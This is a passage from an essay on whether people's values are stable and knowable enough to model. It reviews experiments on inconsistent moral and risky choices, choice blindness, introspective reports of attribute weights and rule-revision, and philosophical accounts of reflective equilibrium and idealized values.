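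The time between sessions is a better clue. As in Converse's repeated interviews, answers further apart in time should be less alike only if people are gradually changing. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was only −0.12, so the drift was slight on average, but with 404 people it is very unlikely to be chance. Birnbaum had found the same pattern in students choosing between gambles.

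The drift differed between people. Keswani and colleagues divided people at the midpoint on two measures, how stable their answers were and how well the models of their successive sessions agreed. They found 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. The stable people gradually relied more on whichever detail mattered most to them, while the unstable people kept using many details and changing how much weight they gave each one.

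Even the drift among the stable people is hard to interpret. Someone who starts by considering eight details and ends by considering three may have worked out what matters, or may be tired of answering questions. A modeller would want to copy the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices together, made more errors than the individual networks for every group, and its gap between the unstable and stable people was 5 points.

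Randomness alone would cause some of these errors. If Joan chooses patient A 60% of the time, even a perfect model of her values can't predict that choice correctly more than 60% of the time. But if randomness were the only cause, that limit would stay the same over time. For the people who were unstable on both measures, a network trained on one session made more and more errors on later questions. The increase was clear for three of the four training sessions and just short of significant for the other. So these people were changing in a way that a fixed set of values doesn't capture, although the change may have been in their effort or attention.

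### Reasons that a points system misses

People can also look inconsistent because the modeller has assumed the wrong kind of rule. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they would decide which patient gets a kidney, and found that many did not simply add up points. One counted having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers or two. Another gave the waiting list more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.

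Suppose Joan follows the yes-or-no rule. She gives a patient with one child priority over a patient with none, but treats patients with one child and two children alike. A model that awards a point per child will find that a child is worth something to her in one case and nothing in the next. It will put the difference down to randomness, although she has followed the same rule both times. Models of two sessions might also disagree just because the sessions happened to include different families. (That wouldn't explain why the disagreement grew with time, however.)

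Other people in the interviews had not made up their minds. Four of the 20 changed their opinion about which details mattered while they were explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then was tempted to count it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six said they were unsure of their decisions, some because they wanted to know more about the patients. A model fitted only to their choices would leave out these doubts and changes of opinion.

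The logistic model also can't distinguish someone who is indifferent from someone who is torn, because in both cases it gives neither patient much of a lead. One person in the interviews chose the patient who had a dependent and then said, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Boerstler and colleagues suggest that other people may pick either patient in a near-tie because they think the two have equally good claims, in which case their values are stable.

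A researcher could try to tell whether Joan is indifferent between two patients or torn between them by making one patient's case slightly stronger. Suppose she has been choosing each patient about half the time, and now learns that the first would gain one more year of life than she had thought. If she had considered their claims exactly equal, she should now choose the first patient nearly every time. If she was torn between one patient's child and the other's extra ten years, one more year probably wouldn't settle the choice.

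## Whether people know what they value

If Joan keeps switching between two kidney patients, a modeller could ask her whether she is torn or doesn't mind. Asking might also settle other conflicts. When she takes cake on some days and fruit on others, she may be able to say which choice was the mistake. But asking will help only if she knows the answer, and she may know some things about her choices and not others.

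Psychologists have mostly tested whether people know what they chose and why. Their results are much less direct evidence about whether people know what they value. Suppose Joan pays a deposit at one of the two care homes she visited for her father. She presumably knows which one she chose, but she may be wrong about why. She says it was the garden, but perhaps she chose that home because she saw it second and was tired of looking. Even if the garden was the reason, she may not know how much she values her father's pleasure in a garden compared with living close enough to visit him every day.

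### Working out one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On their view, when Joan explains why she chose a care home, she works out a plausible reason, as her brother would if asked to explain her choice, rather than finding the cause by looking inward. She will often be right, because plausible reasons are often the real ones, but his explanation would be correct about as often.

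In their best-known experiment, shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair most often, almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all of them said no.

But position may have affected the choice through something the shoppers could report. A shopper who looked along the row from left to right might have found the last pair softest, perhaps because she was comparing it with a fading memory of the others. If she said she chose it for its softness, she was right about why she chose it, though not about why it felt soft. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment fail to identify what people should be able to introspect. It is also hard to tell which shoppers were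 mistaken. With four identical pairs, about a quarter of shoppers would have chosen the right-hand one even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied its influence were presumably correct.

Early critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed one of the supporting studies and found evidence that people had some access to their reasons. The stocking study is also unusual because the researchers asked people to find a difference between identical stockings.

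The experiment still gives a modeller reason to be careful. If Joan took the cake because it was in front, she will probably say that she felt like cake. That may be true, since the cake's position may have made her feel like it. Either way, the modeller won't learn from her explanation that she would have felt like fruit if the cook had put the fruit in front.

### Defending a choice one never made

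Sometimes people may not even know what they chose. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then showed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. A few times, he used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph instead. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025), people pointed out the switch only 13% of the time. They usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

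Strangers' faces are easy to confuse and most people don't care much about them, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a survey on a clipboard. About half rated 12 general principles, such as whether protecting people's personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated 12 issues then in the Swedish news. The scale ran from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

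Some of the statements on the clipboard's first page were on a slip of paper, lightly glued over versions with the opposite meaning. When someone folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back to the page, they saw their own ratings beside the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that this should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, he checked each one by asking, for example, "So you do agree that...?"

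People immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed news issues. Some others said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, which brought the total to just under half. Counted by person, 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals. (That figure sounds more dramatic than it is. If everyone had an even chance of noticing each reversal, 75% would miss at least one.)

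More surprisingly, 53% of the participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer. Three raters agreed unanimously on this after reading transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the experimenters had reversed. Many of the original answers had expressed clear opinions. The reversals people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

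Someone who argues for surveillance a few minutes after rejecting it may care about both privacy and safety. Zaller and Feldman found that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues. Seeing an answer in her own handwriting could remind her of the reasons for it. The experiment is therefore compatible with her having values, but it shows that a modeller can't treat a fluent justification as proof that someone held the opinion before being asked to justify it.

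Asking people how firm their views are helps a little, if the question is specific. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely to notice a reversal of their answers. But people noticed more reversals of answers they had rated close to either end of the scale.

### A mistake or a change of mind

Some philosophers argue that many people who defend a reversed answer have changed their minds, though the obvious interpretation is that they are mistaken about what they think. On this account, a woman who reads the altered page adopts the answer because she believes she gave it. She is right about her present opinion but wrong to think she has held it all along.

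When a person's second answer differs from her first, a modeller should copy the first if the second was a mistake, but the second if she changed her mind. One way to tell is to see whether the new opinion lasts.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, after moving two of them to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out their answers, and the rest also had to give reasons. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

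After a week, people were still on the opposite side from their original answer for 41% of the alterations they had accepted in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%. But people tended to accept alterations to opinions they were less sure of, and those opinions might have changed more even without the alterations.

A fairer comparison includes the alterations that people corrected, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. In that comparison, altering an answer moved people's later ratings by about 12 or 13 points within minutes and about 5 to 7 points after a week, so the lasting effect is smaller than the first figures suggest.

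Strandberg and colleagues also concluded that giving reasons makes the change larger. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had to give reasons shifted their opinions about 10 points further in the next few minutes. This comparison has a similar weakness, because people who had to give reasons corrected more of the alterations, and the ones they accepted may have concerned opinions they held especially loosely. When the researchers included the corrected answers, giving reasons made no clear difference.

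McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, reversed people's answers to questions about religion, such as whether there is life after death. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Their later attitudes moved in the same direction by more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's attitudes typically vary). Religious people were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals. So the effect extends to subjects that many people have thought hard about.

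These shifts are good but not conclusive evidence that some people change their minds, because someone who is wrong about her own opinion could stay wrong for a week. A dispositionalist would want to know what else had changed, such as how she votes or what she tells her friends. If all of that fits the new answer, there is little evidence that she still holds the old opinion.

If people do change their minds in this way, a modeller can alter Joan's opinion by misreporting it to her. For example, if a digital twin wrongly told her "you think managers should be strict", she might hold that view a week later.

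### Noticing without saying so

Both interpretations assume that people failed to notice the switch, but some may have noticed and kept quiet. To test this, Grassi and colleagues asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. In eight of the 30 choices, the computer switched the photograph before asking them to explain their choice. People mentioned 56% of the switches. The researchers later told participants about the trick and showed them all the pairs again. Participants picked out 84% of the switched pairs, including about 83% of those they hadn't mentioned, and rarely picked any others.

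Ten people said nothing about any of the switches, and nine of them later explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others suspected they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had malfunctioned.

Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. On average, the pupils widened more when the computer showed the wrong photograph, whether or not the person mentioned it. This suggests that something in the mind registered the mismatch, though the person may not have been aware of it. An earlier team had found a similar response and attributed it to mental effort.

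The evidence from faces is weaker. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women. They mentioned 60% of the switches, but later identified only 29% of those they hadn't mentioned. They may have failed to notice the rest, or noticed and then forgotten, since strangers' faces are hard to remember. Both samples were small, with usable eye recordings from only 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. People who later identified switched pairs may also have worked out the switches only after learning about the trick, by seeing which picture they liked better and remembering that they had to explain the other one.

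People's trust in the experimenter also affects whether they report a mismatch. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, gave participants hints about how competent the experimenter was. Participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have felt freer to complain or checked more carefully. People can also reasonably doubt their own memory when a competent person hands them a photograph and says they chose it.

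A good deal of apparent choice blindness, especially on computers, probably occurs because participants notice the switch but don't mention it. This explains the political experiments less convincingly. A participant who knew that the tablet showed the wrong answer could have pressed the button to correct it, and would have had little reason to give the tablet's answer again on paper a week later.

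### Reporting how much each thing mattered

Nisbett and Wilson's view implies that an observer who sees the same choices should be able to explain them about as well as the person who made them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices complicated enough to require some weighing. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

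Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how closely each matched what they had done. The shortcuts were choosing on a single attribute, counting every relevant attribute equally, and noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much.

The researchers then used each person's choices to estimate both the weights and the method. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 values A at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695 and B at 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.575, so she chooses A. Someone who counts both equally just adds the scores, getting 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, and chooses B. One choice fits many combinations of weights and methods, but a hundred choices rule out most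 of them.

For each participant, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine weights they had estimated and the nine the participant reported. They also recruited observers, showed each of them all of one participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they described how that participant had chosen. They did not pay the participants for accuracy.

| Choices | Own reports and estimated weights (average correlation) | Observers' reports and estimated weights | Participants who described their method correctly |
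|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | No observers | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 | 47% |

Around 240 people took part in each study, and each of the two comparisons used a little over 200 observers. The participants clearly knew more about their own weights than the observers could infer. They also did better than specialists expected. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44.

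People knew less about their methods. They chose the right description 35% to 47% of the time, well above the 17% or so expected from guessing. But more than half of the participants were wrong about at least one shortcut, and observers did worse than participants.

Some of the high correlations for homes were easy to achieve, because around half of the people in those two studies relied on a single attribute and only had to remember which one. Excluding people who relied on a single attribute lowered the average correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and to 0.52 for films.

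The participants' advantage over observers may come from past experience rather than introspection. Someone may already know that she hates small homes, and report this without having observed herself choosing. Morris and colleagues think experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. How Joan knows her weights hardly matters to a modeller who only wants to know what they are, as long as she is right.

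Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, found a weaker match using fewer choices. People chose 14 times from sets of three options, each described by six attributes, and then divided 100 points among the attributes according to how much each had mattered. The correlation between the weights people reported and those estimated from their choices was about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs. These correlations compare different people on one attribute at a time, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues. Fourteen choices are also too few to estimate anyone's weights precisely, so even simulated people who knew their weights perfectly produced correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65.

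In one of their studies, 239 people repeated the homes task a day or two later. The weights they reported were more stable between the two occasions (an average correlation of 0.76) than the weights estimated from their choices (0.47), though some of that stability may come from remembering the earlier report. The weights people reported on the first occasion predicted 82% of their choices on the second, compared with 84% for predictions from their earlier choices and a third for guessing. A modeller could therefore predict which homes Joan will choose nearly as well by asking her what matters to her as by watching her make 14 choices.

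### What accurate weights leave out

Neither design tests whether people can report a conflict between their values. Morris and colleagues assumed that each person used the same weights throughout, and their checks suggested this was roughly true for homes and films. It might not be true of Joan's choice of a care home. Suppose she gives cost a weight of 0.8 and her father's comfort 0.2 while doing the accounts, and the reverse after visiting him. If she made 50 choices in each state of mind, a single model would estimate a weight of about 0.5 for each. If she then reported that the two mattered equally, her report would match the model, although she had never weighted them equally when choosing.

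Moral choices may also be harder to report honestly than choices between homes. People readily admit that they care about kitchens, but someone who gave fewer kidneys to patients who drink might not want to admit it, even to herself. People also rarely make real choices from a table that labels every consideration. Joan may care whether the staff spoke kindly to her father without ever having put it into words, and she can't report how much weight she gives something she hasn't identified.

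Even an accurate report of how much something influenced a choice is not a report of how much the person values it. Joan could say, correctly, that cost decided the matter, and add that it shouldn't have. Her estimated weights would describe the choice she made and leave out her objection to it. Morris and colleagues did ask participants which method they thought they should have used, but haven't yet analysed the answers. (Whether Joan would still object after more thought is a separate question.)

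People can also choose by attributes that may turn out to matter little to them. In another of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, people read descriptions of three songs, including details such as tempo and how easy each was to dance to, and picked the one they thought they would enjoy most. After listening to all three, only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had picked, compared with the third who would have done so if they had picked at random. Similarly, Joan might be right that she chose the care home for its garden, but discover after a month of visits that the drive matters more to her.

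## Whether reflection removes the inconsistencies

Joan might learn something new about the care home from a month of visits, but she could also think harder about what she already knows. If careful thought would remove her inconsistencies, a consistent model could have endorsed faithfulness. This requires that she want to be consistent and that reflection lead her to one result rather than several.

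### Savage's tickets

Researchers have mostly used gambles to study whether people want to be consistent. When Savage first saw Allais's puzzle, he chose the certain $500,000 and then the 10% chance of $2.5 million, but he later reversed the second choice. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct his reasoning in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. He imagined settling each gamble by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

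| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain money | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice: gamble | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Second choice: 11% chance | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice: 10% chance | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so Savage thought he could ignore them. Without them the two choices are identical, and anyone who takes the certain money in the first should take the 11% chance in the second. An outcome that will be the same whatever you choose shouldn't affect your choice, an idea he called the sure-thing principle.

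The tickets showed Savage that his preferences conflicted, but not which one to give up. He still felt drawn to his original answers. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he kept the preference he formed while looking at the tickets because he approved of looking at the problem that way. Someone who trusted the original description more could have resolved the conflict differently.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether the argument would convince other people. They gave Allais's choices to 29 people, 59% of whom answered as Savage first had. Those people then read an argument for the sure-thing principle, while the rest read an argument against it. Most people in both groups kept their answers, and the argument against the principle was slightly more persuasive. The sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical. However, *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026)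 reports that two much larger recent experiments also found that people keep breaking the principle after reading arguments for it.

In a 1968 experiment, by contrast, MacCrimmon gave business people written arguments on both sides, and they moved towards the standard rules when he then interviewed them face to face. But as Mongin (2019) explains, they may have taken the interviewer's questions as an attempt to persuade them. To avoid this, Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with another round of choices.

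### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Any argument from an experimenter may put pressure on people, so Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people with conflicts between their own decisions. They asked 110 people, mostly students, about six rules. For each rule, people could either have it determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. For example, someone who opted for transitivity and then picked gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. The gambles paid real money, and people decided about each rule before they knew which gambles it would apply to.

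About 85% of people chose each rule. They then made 33 choices among gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to try to get people to break the rules. People broke a rule about as often when they had chosen it (30% of the time) as when they hadn't (24%). Finally, anyone who had chosen a rule and broken it saw the rule next to the conflicting choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

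Some people may go along with any rule they are shown. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about 10% of people chose each opposite rule, and those who did also had a chance to resolve any conflicts. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
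|---|---|---|---|---|
| You choose the same when asked the same question again | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Removing a third option doesn't change your pick from the other two | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Replacing a part that two gambles share doesn't change your pick | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change your pick (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
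| You take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% |

When people reconciled a rule with their choices by changing one or the other, they kept the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. People who had chosen both a rule and its opposite usually dropped the opposite when they saw the two together. So most people weren't just following the screen's prompts, although some figures in the last column are based on as few as seven conflicts.

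The evidence that reflection leads people to follow independence, the rule they break in Allais's puzzle, is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite exactly as often.

In the online results, people with below-average scores on a test of reflection changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped that rule (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). If careful thought had led people to change their choices, the high scorers should have been especially likely to do so. Those who changed their choices also made their first click sooner than those who dropped the rule, after 28 seconds on average compared with 41. They may have been surer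 of what they wanted, or may have spent less time working out what the rule implied.

When people leave a conflict unresolved, that is not good evidence of what they want either. In the laboratory, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, so more of them chose rules and faced conflicts. There the share left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last, probably because many people were tired.

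### Why later experiments disagree

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original method gave extra weight to people who broke many rules, and to rules that came up in many questions. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found that people were clearly more willing to fit their choices to the real rule than to its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about removing a third option. The original method gives this result for three rules. There may have been too little data to show a difference for some of the others. For example, only 5% of people had chosen the opposite of the rule about answering the same question the same way.

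They then ran a new online experiment on the third-option rule with 451 Americans. People who had chosen the rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the original result for that rule, but the rate is far lower than in the laboratory. More worryingly, 78% of people chose the rule and 51% chose its opposite, so at least 29% chose both. Those people either didn't understand what they were choosing or didn't much care.

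Bayle and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people didn't revise their choices to fit some rules. People may reject those rules, as Slovic and Tversky's experiment suggests for independence, or may find them too complicated to see how their choices break them. Explaining a rule better would help only in the second case, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between the two reasons.

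In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Herweg, Hippel and colleagues found nearly the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result. They tested 237 people in Bonn on four rules, which they called "choice assistants", and left out the opposite rules. They also used gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In this one, a random draw decides which column pays.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
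|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. Gamble 1 also gives a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for gamble 2, so it is better by the last rule in the earlier table. But if the final column comes up, someone who took gamble 1 gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. People may take gamble 2 to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, Loomes and colleagues found that 42% of people did so.

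At the end, all the participants in Bonn reviewed all their decisions, including those that fitted the rules. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fell clearly into one of these groups, 70% were intentional.

Much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had chosen the rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never wanted it. Herweg and colleagues' figures imply that, among people who had chosen the rule at the start, about 71 violations ended with changed choices and 49 with a rejected rule. That is 59% in favour of the rule, much closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's 79%.

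Counting everyone makes sense if the aim is to find out whether people in general want to be consistent. But it also means that someone who turned down a rule, broke it and clicked through the final stage without reading would count as intentionally inconsistent, just like someone who had thought hard and rejected the rule.

In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) presented the same experiment as a test of whether people would delegate their choices to someone who follows the rules. Willingness depended heavily on the rule. In Bonn, 83% would delegate to someone following the rule of picking the gamble with the better chances, but only 40% would do so for the rule about replacing a shared part. A refusal is hard to interpret, because people generally dislike having someone else choose for them, and a person who expects to follow a rule anyway gains little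 by delegating.

The layout of a question can also remove an inconsistency without reflection. When another 112 people in Bonn saw the gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances, nobody took a gamble with worse chances. The lists made the better gamble easier to spot, but they didn't show which prizes would come up together, and so removed the reason for regret.

### Pressure to please the experimenter

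People who revise their choices may be trying to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules give a rough idea of how often people follow a rule just because they chose it and it is on the screen. People changed their choices to fit the opposite rules in 20% of conflicts and the real rules in 47%. Obedience could therefore explain a good part of the revision, perhaps all of it for independence, but probably not most of it for transitivity or the third-option rule.

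The opposite rules don't measure the pressure to look sensible, because someone who feels it will follow a sensible rule and drop an absurd one. Herweg and colleagues point out that the absurd rules may have made the ordinary ones look better, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly told people their choices were inconsistent with the rule. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment in Bonn, which left out the absurd rules, 68% of people chose transitivity, compared with 83% in the original experiment. But they also changed several other things, so the difference can't be attributed to that pressure alone.

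A modeller can reasonably assume that many people want to obey simple rules like transitivity. It is much less safe to assume this about independence, so a modeller who removes Joan's violations of independence might remove something she would defend.

### Three ways to become consistent

Even someone who wants to be consistent has to decide what to change. If Joan's preferences run in a circle, reversing any one of them may break the circle. The original gambles had this problem. One choice could conflict with several others at once, so people could restore consistency by changing either that choice or the others. Bayle and colleagues altered the gambles to make each conflict separate.

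Beliefs raise the same problem. Suppose Joan accepts three claims about her father:

- A: Children ought to look after their parents at home.
- If A, then B: If children ought to look after their parents at home, Joan ought to give up her job.
- Not-B: It is not true that Joan ought to give up her job.

They can't all be true, but any two of them can.

| Joan gives up | What she then thinks |
|---|---|
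| A | Children have no general duty to look after their parents at home, and she can keep her job |
| If A, then B | She has the duty, but can meet it without resigning, perhaps by paying a carer during the day |
| Not-B | She ought to resign |

Logic rules out keeping all three claims, but it doesn't favour any of these results over the others. The order in which she considers the claims might determine the result. Suppose she takes them one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts what she has already accepted. She will then reject whichever claim comes last. If her brother starts with the duty to parents and then persuades her that she can't meet it while working, she will conclude that she ought to resign. If a colleague first gets her to agree that she needn't resign, and then that the duty would require it, she will conclude that there is no such duty. There are six possible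 orders, and two of them lead to each result.

Joan could avoid this by giving up whichever claim she is least sure of. If she is 90% sure of A, 80% sure of "if A, then B" and 60% sure of not-B, she should give up not-B whatever the order. But the order may also affect how sure she is of each claim. Lee and Holyoak found that people's ratings of snacks shifted to support choices they had just made, and an evening talking about duty could similarly make Joan surer of A.

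She could also keep some confidence in every claim. Suppose "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Then at most two of the three claims are true, so her confidence in them should add up to no more than 200%. If she is 80% sure of each, the total is 240%, and lowering each to about 67% would make her consistent. She would not have rejected any of the claims, but she would still have to decide whether to resign.

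### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of how to settle such conflicts comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he asked what justifies our rules of reasoning, and answered that we adjust rules and particular inferences to fit each other. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change.

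John Rawls applied this idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgments, which are the ones she makes calmly and without a stake in the answer. She looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and she continues until her principles and judgments fit together. Rawls later used the term "wide reflective equilibrium" for the version in which she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

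This fairly describes how thoughtful people proceed, and it is good advice for Joan. She should distrust a judgment she made while exhausted, for example, and ask whether she would expect her brother to resign in her place. But she could reach an equilibrium by giving up any of her three claims, if she adjusted her other views to match. Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium and declined to speculate about the answer.

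### Better-informed versions of oneself

Richard Brandt worried that someone could reach such an equilibrium just by rearranging her prejudices. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing desires against facts instead. On his view, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid thought about all the relevant information. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. If Joan dreads care homes only because of one grim visit when she was six, the dread might fade as she took in what her local homes are like today.

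Peter Railton gave the idea a different form in *Moral Realism* (1986). He describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and for Railton this is what makes the fluids good for him. The informed version acts as an adviser, which matters because the two may need different things. A fully informed Joan, for example, would have no reason to visit any care homes, but she might well want the actual Joan to visit several.

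Lonnie lacks one simple fact, but Joan's adviser would have to know what it is like to nurse a parent for ten years and what it is like to spend those years working and visiting at weekends. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could put all such knowledge together. The adviser can't learn what a life is like just by reading about it, and if she lived one life after another, each would change her and so alter how she experienced the next. She could instead forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But those memories would come from people with different outlooks, and they might not combine into one opinion.

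Connie Rosati raises another difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person's character affects what she can appreciate. A woman who finds deep satisfaction in family duty and one who finds it stifling will understand the same ten years differently. An adviser who could fully appreciate both perspectives would resemble neither woman, so Joan would have little reason to treat the adviser's preferences as her own.

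One reply to the objection that full information is impossible is to require less information. An adviser who only has to compare two ways of looking after one old man needn't have lived every possible life. But a less informed adviser may give different advice depending on what she has learned so far.

### Choosing how to reflect

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky didn't assume that this would always give one clear answer. He used "spread" for when the result is unpredictable or depends on chance, and "muddle" for when the person would still contradict herself. Joan's case has a lot of spread if the order of a few conversations decides whether she resigns, and it has muddle if she would still be torn after all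 of them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed sufficiently.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), doubts that there is a single right way to work out what someone would want after reflection. People could reflect alone or in company, for a month or a thousand years, with or without changing their own brains, and these processes could easily lead them to different values. Letting a person's ideal self choose the process doesn't solve the problem, because the person would first need a process to work out who that ideal self is. Carlsmith thinks that people may sometimes have to decide what to value, rather than discover what they valued all along.

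That conclusion seems right where several processes all look reasonable to the person but give different answers. It doesn't follow that every answer is acceptable. Every sensible version of Lonnie's reflection would include finding out that he is dehydrated, and would lead him to conclude that he shouldn't drink the milk.

### Order effects in philosophers

These arguments show that reflection could lead one person to different results. Experiments can help show whether it does. Professional philosophers are useful subjects because they have practised thinking about moral cases and looking for inconsistencies.

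Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas to more than 300 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and people outside universities. The dilemmas included one in which pushing a person off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five others, and one in which switching the trolley to another track would kill one person instead of five. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

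The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This matters more than a changed rating of one case because, in reflective equilibrium, people use their principles to correct other judgments, so the effect of order could spread to many cases.

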